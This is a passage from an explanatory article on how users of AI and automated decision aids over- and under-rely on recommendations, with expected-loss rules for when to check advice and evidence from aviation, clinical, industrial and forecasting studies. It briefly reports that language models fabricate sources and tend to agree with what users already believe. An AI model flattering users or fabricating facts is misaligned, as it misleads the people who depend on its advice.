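# Training users of AI decision-support tools to know when to accept a recommendation and when to challenge it

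## What decision aids do and how their users go wrong

A decision aid is a system that recommends a diagnosis, choice or action to a person who makes the final decision. Examples from engineering and operations include a vibration monitor that attributes a pump's noise to a worn bearing, flight-deck software that proposes a diversion airport, an advisory program in a refinery control room, and a coding assistant that suggests a patch for a failing test. A decision against the aid's recommendation is called an override. People usually base an override on other evidence, such as a gauge, a log, a second instrument or long experience with the machine.

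People rely on automated systems both too much and too little, and did so well before modern AI. In 1995 the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for a day or more until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them, and the mills lost much of the benefit.

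### Alarms and recommendations

A decision aid with an alarm function monitors a process and alerts the user when it detects something abnormal, such as a temperature out of range or an insecure line of code. One with a recommendation function suggests a cause or an action, such as replacing a bearing, closing a valve or diverting to another airport. Many products have both functions.

The distinction matters because users catch the two kinds of mistake in different ways. They can check a wrong recommendation against the other evidence. When the aid fails to raise an alarm, they have nothing to check, so they will find the problem only if they inspect the process unprompted, which is the work the alarm is meant to spare them.

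Alarms can also be false, and when the fault is rare, most of them will be. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, and a detector catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks, it will give 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in eleven is real. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common reason operators neglect automation. They argued that designers often cause the problem by setting the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the fault is.

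### The four outcomes

An aid's advice is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts or overrides it, so there are four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how often each can occur with a current AI system. In it, 240 adults with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable, using photographs, specifications and a language model's verdict. Independent automotive experts had already determined the right answers, and the researchers chose cases so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time. Pricing used cars differs greatly from process control, but the task has the same structure, and few engineering studies report all four figures so clearly. The table shows each outcome as a share of all decisions made by the 60 participants who got only an overall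 verdict from the AI.

| | User accepts | User overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right advice accepted: 50.8% | Right advice overridden (under-reliance): 24.2% |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance): 14.1% | Wrong advice overridden: 10.9% |

Over-reliance means accepting an aid's output when it is wrong, or using the aid where it should not be used. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring its output when it is right. Under-reliance was the more frequent error in this group. Participants decided correctly about 62% of the time, but would have been correct 75% of the time if they had accepted every verdict.

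The balance between the two errors varies by task. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with help from two AI systems, found far lower rates of both. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from the AI's help. When they started with a right answer, the AI misled them 1.7% of the time, though that figure rose above 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table, because *AI, Take the Wheel* measures each error as a share of the cases in which it could have happened and takes account of the team's own first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a similar scheme, which separates users who changed their answer because of the advice from those who already agreed with it.

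Appropriate reliance means accepting right recommendations and overriding wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a two-part definition in which users must be able to tell right advice from wrong and must act on the difference. An operator who suspects that a recommendation is wrong but follows it because the shift supervisor expects it meets only the first part.

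Discrimination is the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. It differs from how often a user accepts advice, though the two are easy to confuse. In the used-car experiment, some participants in the other groups also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, with a written explanation of each conclusion. They accepted more right advice than the people in the table (77% compared with 68%), but also more wrong advice (65% compared with 56%). The gap between the two rates, a rough gauge of discrimination, was nearly the same, at 13 points compared with 12.

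Their accuracy still rose, from about 62% to 67%, because the AI was right three times in four and they agreed with it more often. If the AI had been right only half the time and participants had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have risen by less than one point instead of five. Mishra and colleagues had few cases in which the AI was wrong, and they could not confirm in their test across all four groups that overrides of wrong advice had fallen. But they found no sign that richer displays helped people spot errors.

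### Names for the errors

Much of the vocabulary dates from the mid-1990s, when researchers were studying cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman and Riley divided people's interactions with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that an operator voluntarily switches the automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, and disuse is under-reliance, where operators neglect or underuse the automation. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with it. Parasuraman and Riley added that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so some apparent user errors start with design and management decisions that user training cannot change. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, treated it as established that operators often both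 misuse and disuse automation.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996 for the tendency to favour a machine's output over other available evidence, including evidence that contradicts it. For example, a pilot's diagnostic display might report an engine fire while the temperature, vibration and oil pressure all read normal. The pilot shows automation bias if they give the display more weight than the three instruments together just because the display is automated.

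The bias is a tendency; the errors are what comes of it. Skitka, in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research programme she ran with Mosier, describes two:

- A commission error is following a recommendation that is wrong. A maintenance technician replaces a fuel pump because the diagnostic program says so, although the pressure reading on the bench shows that the pump works.
- An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A programmer approves a change containing an obvious security flaw because the automatic scanner returned no warnings.

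Over-reliance is a broader term than bias. A technician with no pressure gauge and no other way to test the pump may also accept the wrong diagnosis, and that counts as over-reliance in the table. But we can learn little about bias from this case, because the technician had no competing evidence to neglect.

Complacency means checking an aid less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so it can exist even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a control-room operator used to compare the computed level in a storage tank with an independent gauge every hour, but stopped after a year without problems. Stopping may be sensible if the tank holds cooling water and an overflow would only wet the floor, but it is complacent if the tank holds petrol, even if the computed level was correct all year. Complacency is harder to prove than a commission error because the standard depends on the consequences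 as well as on the aid.

Skitka reports an early experiment that measured both omission and commission errors. In a simplified flight simulation, eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and reporting their position as they passed points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that served as both an alarm and a recommender, announcing events and telling them what to do. The experimenters told these participants that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and other instruments always were. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

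Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. So the events were not hard to see; people overlooked them because they had an aid that usually pointed such things out. Users also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none. On average, users estimated the aid's reliability at about 82% when it was 94%, so overestimating it does not explain why they followed the wrong instructions.

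The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid helped more on the 88 ordinary events than it hurt on the other 12. Students working for course credit are poor substitutes for airline pilots, and missing a gauge in a simulation has no real consequences. Even so, the pattern explains why simply telling users to distrust the machine is bad advice, since users who ignored this aid altogether would have made more errors than they avoided.

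The size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. For this it cites a 2017 review, which predates today's AI assistants, but it also reports growing evidence of the bias in work with generative AI. A rate measured in one laboratory task is therefore a weak guide to the rate in a particular control room.

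### How language-model assistants differ

The aid in Skitka's experiment monitored a few gauges and map points and could give only a short, fixed list of messages, each clearly either correct or incorrect. Many industrial aids still work this way. A language-model assistant, by contrast, is software that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce new text, including program code, in reply to requests in ordinary language. An engineer can ask it why a compressor keeps tripping, then ask for a repair plan, and then for a script to log the results.

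Answers to open questions fit the four-outcome table less neatly. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that such answers can be partly correct or a matter of judgement. One of their examples of over-reliance is a programmer who accepts generated code that contains a security vulnerability. That code may do exactly what the programmer asked for. The right response is then to keep most of the code and fix the vulnerability, a skill that a choice between accepting and overriding doesn't capture.

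Language models also make errors that look different from those of older predictive systems, because they can word a fabrication as fluently, and often as confidently, as a fact. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief with six non-existent cases that a language model had supplied. They add that language models tend to agree with what a user already believes, and that a trustworthy measure of uncertainty is harder to compute for their answers than for the output of older systems. A classifier that reports "bearing wear, 62%" at least gives the technician an estimate of uncertainty, which the technician can question.

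There is little evidence that all this makes automation bias worse, though it seems reasonable to expect so. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the effect of fluent and assured language a plausible concern but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. Researchers have studied automation bias more closely in medicine than in most engineering fields, so the evidence is probably no stronger elsewhere.

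Decision aids also differ in breadth. A fixed-function aid, such as a vibration monitor, has an obvious boundary, but a general assistant will answer almost anything. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this can create an illusion that it is competent at everything. Bengio and colleagues call its performance "jagged" because leading systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail on others that look simpler. Users who decide which answers to check by how hard the question would be for a human colleague will therefore sometimes check the wrong ones.

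The uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do reliably also shifts over time. Bengio and colleagues report that, within one year, the programming tasks AI agents could complete reliably went from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. A new version of an assistant may fix a weakness its users have learned to watch for, or introduce one they have never seen. If users keep their old habits, they will override advice that is now right in the first case and accept advice that is now wrong in the second. Operators who learned the quirks of a fixed-function alarm could expect that knowledge to last as long as the equipment, but users of an AI assistant may need to relearn its quirks with every release.

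Making users warier is not enough to help them tell right advice from wrong. A course that taught only suspicion would lead them to accept fewer wrong recommendations but also to override more right ones, the reverse of the used-car result. To judge whether training worked, we therefore need to know what users did when the aid was right, as well as whether they made fewer over-reliance errors.

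## When accepting a recommendation is the better choice

When a maintenance technician and a decision aid disagree about whether a pump needs a new bearing, there may be no time for a second look. In that case, if the two possible mistakes would be equally bad, the technician should accept the recommendation whenever the aid is more likely than the technician to be right about this kind of case.

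Suppose the aid is right in 90% of such cases and the technician, working alone, in 75%. Cases where both are right or both are wrong don't contribute to the 15-point gap, so the aid must be right in most of their disagreements. If their mistakes are unrelated, then in 1,000 cases only the aid will be right in 225 and only the technician in 75. A technician who always insisted on their own view, however sure they felt, would be wrong in three out of four disagreements.

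Whether to accept a recommendation depends on how accurate the aid and the user each are on the kind of case at hand. An aid that is right 90% of the time overall may do much worse on pumps that have just restarted after an overhaul, while a technician who did the overhaul may do much better.

Mistakes are rarely equally serious, though. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed deciding whether a person or a machine should handle a failure-detection task by comparing their expected losses, which depend on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how serious each error is and how common failures are. The same comparison works for a single recommendation. Suppose the aid recommends keeping a pump running. If the advice is wrong and the technician accepts it, the pump seizes, at a cost of $40,000. If the advice is right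 but the technician shuts the pump down, the plant loses $5,000 of production. With a 5% chance that the advice is wrong, accepting it costs $2,000 on average and overriding it costs $4,750, so the technician should accept. Above about an 11% chance of error, overriding costs less on average, so the technician should override even advice that is 85% likely to be right.

### When a check pays

The technician can often check before deciding, for instance by taking a reading with a hand-held vibration meter. Compared with simply accepting the advice, a check pays when

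p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

| Symbol | Meaning | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the advice is wrong | 5% or 0.5% |
| d | Chance that the check catches wrong advice | 80% |
| L | Loss from following wrong advice | $40,000 |
| c | Cost of the check | $300 |
| f | Chance that the check leads the user to reject right advice | 2% |
| M | Loss from rejecting right advice | $5,000 |

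The left side is the average loss that the check prevents, and the right side is the cost of the check, including the technician's time and the occasional needless shutdown. When p is 5%, the check prevents $1,600 of loss on average and costs $395, so it is well worth doing. When p is 0.5%, it costs about $400 but prevents only $160 of loss on average.

With these figures, the technician should accept the recommendation when p, the probability that it is wrong, is below about 1.2%. Between 1.2% and roughly 36%, the technician should check it. Above 36%, the technician should override it and shut the pump down at once, because errors are then too likely to rely on a check that misses one in five.

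Even when the average p is low, checking can be worthwhile for a group of recommendations in which errors are concentrated. Suppose the aid is wrong in 5 of 1,000 recommendations, and 4 of those 5 errors fall among the 100 that concern newly restarted pumps. Checking only those 100 would save about $88,000 net, whereas checking all 1,000 would lose about $240,000.

The quality of the check matters as much as p. If a hurried technician catches only 20% of errors, the check at p = 5% costs $395 and prevents $400 of loss, a net gain of only $5. If a nervous technician rejects 30% of correct advice after checking, the check costs $1,725, more than the $1,600 of loss it prevents. Training that makes people more suspicious without making them better at reading the meter can therefore make a useful check harmful.

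The rule also assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops that assumption in a mathematical model of workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and verify the result. A worker who catches an error must redo the task, which takes effort and may fail. If our technician finds the true fault only 75% of the time and spends $1,000 looking for it, each catch is worth $29,000 instead of $40,000. The check at p = 5% is still worthwhile, with a benefit of $1,160. Unlike the pump rule, the model leaves out cases where a worker rejects correct advice, so it somewhat overstates the value of checking.

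Huang and colleagues use the model to show that small differences in skill at spotting errors can produce abrupt differences in what a rational worker does. They also show that, even without bias, workers may sensibly check less than their employer would like, because the two bear different shares of the losses from errors and the effort of checking. A technician who bears only an eighth of the loss from a seized pump but does all the work of checking would value the check at $200 and skip it. More training in how to check would not change that calculation much.

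To check selectively, users need a way to tell risky recommendations from safe ones. They can learn the describable kinds of case that the tool often gets wrong, or they can use the tool's stated confidence, provided that lower confidence goes with more errors. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four language models on six document tasks from financial services and calculated how much output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1%. With plain instructions, the models stated no confidence, so a reviewer would have to read everything. When the models also had to cite their sources and state their confidence, the share fell to 49%. Ahuja chose the confidence cut-off using half of the cases and tested it on the rest, where it kept errors within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups.

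Those figures come from one small study, mostly of synthetic documents that were tidier than real ones, and no human reviewers took part. The confidence signal was also uneven. On summaries of real public filings, it scored 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a reviewer who skipped checking the "confident" summaries would have been choosing almost at random.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

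Many researchers have judged users by whether they accept advice about as often as it is right. As Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues explain in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, an expert following this guideline would accept the advice of an 80% accurate aid in around 80% of cases, but matching the rate does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose three operators each accept 80 of 100 recommendations from this aid, on questions with two possible answers. An operator who overrides exactly the 20 wrong recommendations gets every case right. One who picks 20 to override at random gets about 68 right, and one who overrides 20 good recommendations gets only 60 right.

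Studies commonly report acceptance rates. Of the 22 experiments in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, eight reported how often users agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions. This measure is more useful, but it can rise just because people defer more to a good aid.

Two better measures require users to commit to an answer before they see the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did:

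- Relative AI reliance looks at cases where the user starts out wrong and the advice is right. It is the share of those cases in which the user switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance looks at cases where the user starts out right and the advice is wrong. It is the share in which the user keeps the right answer.

This example comes from medicine because few engineering studies publish the necessary counts. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed a study in which 12 radiologists classified knee scans with simulated AI advice. When the radiologists started out wrong and got right advice, they switched in 46 of 284 cases (16%). When they started out right and got wrong advice, they kept their answer in 202 of 223 cases (91%). They resisted most of the wrong advice but also missed most chances to correct their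 errors. An overall acceptance rate would have combined these two results into one number.

Most industrial tools don't record what the user thought before seeing the advice. Once the right answers are known, an employer can still compare how often users override right advice with how often they override wrong advice.

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the AI was right in 75% of trials. Across all four groups, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore overrode about 28% of the right advice (20.8 out of 75) and about 39% of the wrong advice (9.7 out of 25), so they did distinguish between the two, but only weakly.

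Each question had only two answers, reasonable or overpriced, so overriding wrong advice always produced the right answer. The participants' accuracy was therefore 75 − 20.8 + 9.7, or about 64%, 11 points below the AI's. Fewer than a third of their overrides were right. The experiment had no group that judged the cars without the AI, so we can't tell whether it helped the participants.

Participants who saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications were also swayed when the two matched, even though the researchers had arranged the cases so that the AI was right equally often whether or not they did. When participants could see that the conclusions matched, they overrode only 25% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when the display hid the match. Seeing a mismatch made almost no difference. Participants got no feedback on their performance during the task,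 so they couldn't learn that agreement was uninformative. In terms of the pump rule, they lowered their estimate of p without good reason when they saw a match.

### When the aid is better than its user

The more often an aid is right, the better users must be at spotting its errors for overrides to raise accuracy. When a question has two possible answers, overriding helps only if the user rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones. If the aid is right 75% of the time, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones three to one, so the user must override wrong ones at more than three times the rate of right ones. The used-car participants overrode wrong recommendations at 1.4 times the rate of right ones. The ratio must exceed 19 if the aid is right 95% of the time, and 99 if it is right 99% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the ratio must be higher still, because a user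 can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and whenever the two agree, the final decision is the answer they share. Then the pair outperforms both the AI alone and the person alone if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. They then looked at seven clinical datasets in which clinicians gave their own answer, saw the advice and made a final decision. The last two columns count the cases in which the clinicians disagreed with the advice and kept their own answer.

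| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Kept a right answer | Kept a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
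| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

In the top four rows, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians using the AI did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, the clinicians were slightly better than the AI, and clinicians using the AI did better than either alone. The gain on spinal X-rays was large, but that study involved only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

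Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the top four rows a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI gradually makes people less willing to correct it, but the counts point to a different explanation.

In those four studies, clinicians whose initial answer was right resisted wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time, but those whose initial answer was wrong also rejected right advice 59% to 84% of the time. This looks more like under-reliance than over-reliance. All four studies used simulated advice, and clinicians might respond differently to a tool they know from daily work.

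*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar split between cases where the AI was better alone and cases where the person was. It combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before most work on generative AI, and measured differences in standard deviations so that unlike tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone, whereas when the person was better, it did 0.46 better than the person alone.

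Two tasks from one study, with the same interface and AI accuracy, illustrate the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying bird images, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

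The newest evidence, from October 2026, covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have made mistakes that the researchers' small audits missed. Still, the shortfall remains even with much more capable AI.

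People and AI got better results when they handled different parts of a task, which suggests that asking both to make the same decision may be part of the problem. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

A plant may still have reason to keep the person involved when the aid is more accurate, because accuracy counts every mistake equally, even though some mistakes cost the plant more than others. Suppose a technician overrides the aid eight times, shutting down seven healthy pumps and saving one from seizing. The technician and the aid together make six more mistakes than the aid would have made alone. But the needless shutdowns cost $35,000 and the rescue saves $40,000, so the plant is $5,000 ahead before the cost of any checks.

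### What the user may still know

The used-car participants had much the same photographs and specifications as the AI, so they could add little beyond their own interpretation of them. People at work often have information that the tool lacks. A technician may know that a colleague fitted the vibration sensor badly yesterday, that the plant switched to a thicker fluid this morning, or that a crew is hammering on the next pipe. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema but doesn't account for the leg he has just broken.

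Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much one such fact can matter. Suppose an aid detects 90% of cracked impellers and wrongly reports a crack in 5% of sound ones. If 2% of pumps like this one have a crack, a reported crack is real only about 27% of the time. But if the technician knows that this pump ran dry overnight, and that 30% of pumps that run dry crack, the same report is right about 89% of the time, so the technician's private knowledge is a reason to accept the advice. Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that much over-reliance comes from ignoring how likely the fault was before the report and treating the aid's reliability as the probability of the fault. The technician should adjust for the dry running unless the aid has already taken it into account, in which case the same fact would count twice.

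People can know something relevant that an algorithm doesn't and still use that knowledge badly. The clearest evidence comes from bail hearings, where judges can override an algorithm's recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed more likely to use relevant information it lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events.

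Demand planners, who adjust computer forecasts of how much stock a firm will need, have a similar record. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to do harm, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the cut was large. Planners showed little sign of making good use of facts the software lacked, and seemed to respond more to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

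Two field experiments in the spare-parts trade suggest that the value of people's knowledge depends on where they apply it. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that profit fell by 5.77% when merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool's decisions. The overrides raised profit on products whose sales were still growing but lowered it on mature and declining ones. One likely reason is that new products have short sales histories, so the tool has less data to use and the merchant's knowledge can add more.

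In the later experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants could instead change the sales forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm, which then calculated the stock levels. Profit was 4.92% higher than under full automation. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so they do not prove that changing inputs is better than overriding results. But the idea fits a suggestion in George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an account of the earlier experiment, that buyers could choose which products to stock and leave the allocation to the algorithm.

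A technician can sometimes do the same. If the pump aid has a field for the type of fluid, the technician can enter the new fluid and run the diagnosis again. An override makes more sense when the technician has no way to enter the fact into the tool and can explain why it would change the answer.

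## Why users follow wrong advice and reject right advice

People learn how far to rely on an aid mostly by using it. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) described this learning as two feedback loops. In the first, right advice builds trust, so the user checks less. Because the aid is usually right, nothing bad happens, and the user checks even less. In the second, a failure sharply reduces trust, and the user goes back to checking.

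They tested this on 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a part such as a valve or sensor failed, an aid proposed a diagnosis and offered to carry out the repair. Students could check the diagnosis first by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, each of which appeared for ten seconds. The students knew how to read these because the researchers had trained them for about four hours to diagnose the faults by hand and had excluded anyone who failed a test. The researchers also warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them always to check it.

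Each session ended with a false diagnosis. Half of the students had also seen one at the start of the session, while the other half had seen only correct ones. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure accepted the final false diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Eleven errors are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups had heard the same warning, so seeing a failure must have had an effect beyond that of the warning.

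The results support the second loop better than the first. Among students who saw no failure until the end of a two-hour session, trust rose over the first hour and a half, as the theory predicts, but they checked about as thoroughly late in the session as early on. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses also made fewer errors than those who had seen five (three of 22 against six of 22), though that difference could easily be chance. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report the same experiment alongside an earlier one and note that such habits usually take months or years to form at work, so the first loop may be too slow to appear in a two-hour session.

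After a failure, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but students who had seen an early failure kept checking even as their trust returned. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, against 92.0% for the others. Asking operators how much they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to find out how they use it. According to slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, people will ignore automation they trust if they enjoy doing the task themselves, and will use automation they distrust if a heavy workload or a company rule leaves them little choice. Managers can change the workload and the rule, whatever operators think of the tool.

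### Three routes to a commission error

The simulator recorded which readings each student opened. Straight after the final decision, the researchers stopped it and asked what the student had seen. The 11 students who accepted the false diagnosis had got there by different routes:

- **Incomplete checking.** Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- **Looking without taking in.** Four had opened every necessary reading but could not correctly report what it showed. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was far too low.
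- **Discounting.** One had opened everything and could describe the contradiction, but accepted the diagnosis anyway and could give no clear reason.

The evidence for the second, more surprising route needs some care because the students answered after they had accepted the diagnosis. Some may have noticed the low flow and then misremembered it to fit their decision. The earlier experiment makes that less likely because it recorded behaviour during the task itself. Of the 42 students who worked with an aid, 18 (43%) accepted a false diagnosis, although 13 of the 14 students who worked without one identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace, even though the readings contradicted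 the diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues cite a similar finding from a simulator study, in which professional pilots looked at the display showing what mode their flight computer was in and still made errors that the display should have prevented.

Telling people to check more would help with the first route only. Across the two experiments, 13 of the 29 students who accepted a false diagnosis had left their checks incomplete. Even if all 13 had finished checking and noticed the problem, 16 errors would have remained. In the pump rule, an instruction to check more often does not change *d*, the chance that the check catches wrong advice. People who look at a reading without taking it in need a reason to compare it with what the diagnosis predicts. People who discount a contradiction need to know which source to believe, or may need permission to act on the contradiction.

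People also skipped laborious checks more often. In the earlier experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, but 91.1% when they also had to operate the system and watch how it responded. Students whose aid carried out repairs for them were the most likely to skip operating the system. For a maintenance technician, the equivalent would be reading the pressure gauge but not closing the valve to see whether the pressure holds.

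### Competition for attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute most of this to attention. They reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, and concluded that the two overlap. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It is easy to pay less attention to an aid that is nearly always right. The user may stop opening the readings, or may open them while thinking about something else, which would account for the first two routes. Attention explains less well why a student saw the contradiction and still went along with the aid, but that was one error in 11.

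The spacecraft experiments created this competition by having students record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute while they dealt with faults. A control-room operator who is answering the radio and filling in the shift log is in much the same position. But a heavy workload isn't necessary for automation bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that other researchers have found it in people with only one task, and that the difficulty of verifying the advice may itself be a cause.

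Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The last claim is too strong if "prevent" means "reduce", but fairer if it means "eliminate". In the experiment that Manzey helped to run, an early failure of the aid cut commission errors by more than three quarters. But two of the students who had already seen the aid fail still accepted its next false diagnosis, even though all 88 students had clear instructions to check every diagnosis.

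### Wrong advice and missing advice

People make more errors when an aid gives a wrong diagnosis than when it gives none. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested this in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015). Participants in a process-control simulation worked with a perfect diagnostic aid for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Losing the aid made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more. The experiment was designed to avoid a problem that made earlier comparisons hard to interpret, which was that participants had expected one kind of failure more than the other.

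The likely reason is that people notice when a diagnosis is missing and know they have to make one themselves, which they can do if they have kept the skill. A wrong diagnosis looks like a right one, so they see no reason to start making their own.

That reasoning does not cover missed alarms, which give the user no cue to start looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop fits Skitka's finding that people with an aid overlooked events it failed to flag.

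Wrong advice may do more harm when an aid recommends an action than when it only describes the problem. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid reported whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended what to do about it. With either aid, pilots made better decisions when it was right but worse decisions than with no aid when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that something didn't fit. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended an action. In the spacecraft simulator, by contrast, students accepted the false diagnosis about as often whether the aid only diagnosed the fault (six of 14), also listed the repairs (seven of 14) or carried them out as well (five of 14). With only 14 students in each group, a sizeable difference could have gone undetected,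 so the pilots' result probably deserves more weight.

### Time pressure and experience

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes users rely more on an aid. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Their own experiment suggests why a simple count of errors may not settle the question. They asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The specialists worked first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. For half of the images they had a ten-second countdown.

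The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a common type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), a specialist who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without, but these final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. Across all the images, the specialists also moved further towards the AI's figure when they were short of time.

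The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often the AI's advice misled specialists when it was wrong. But the specialists never did a second round without the AI, and some of the 38 might have changed their minds anyway. The AI's advice also led specialists to correct 29 wrong answers and brought the average estimate closer to the truth.

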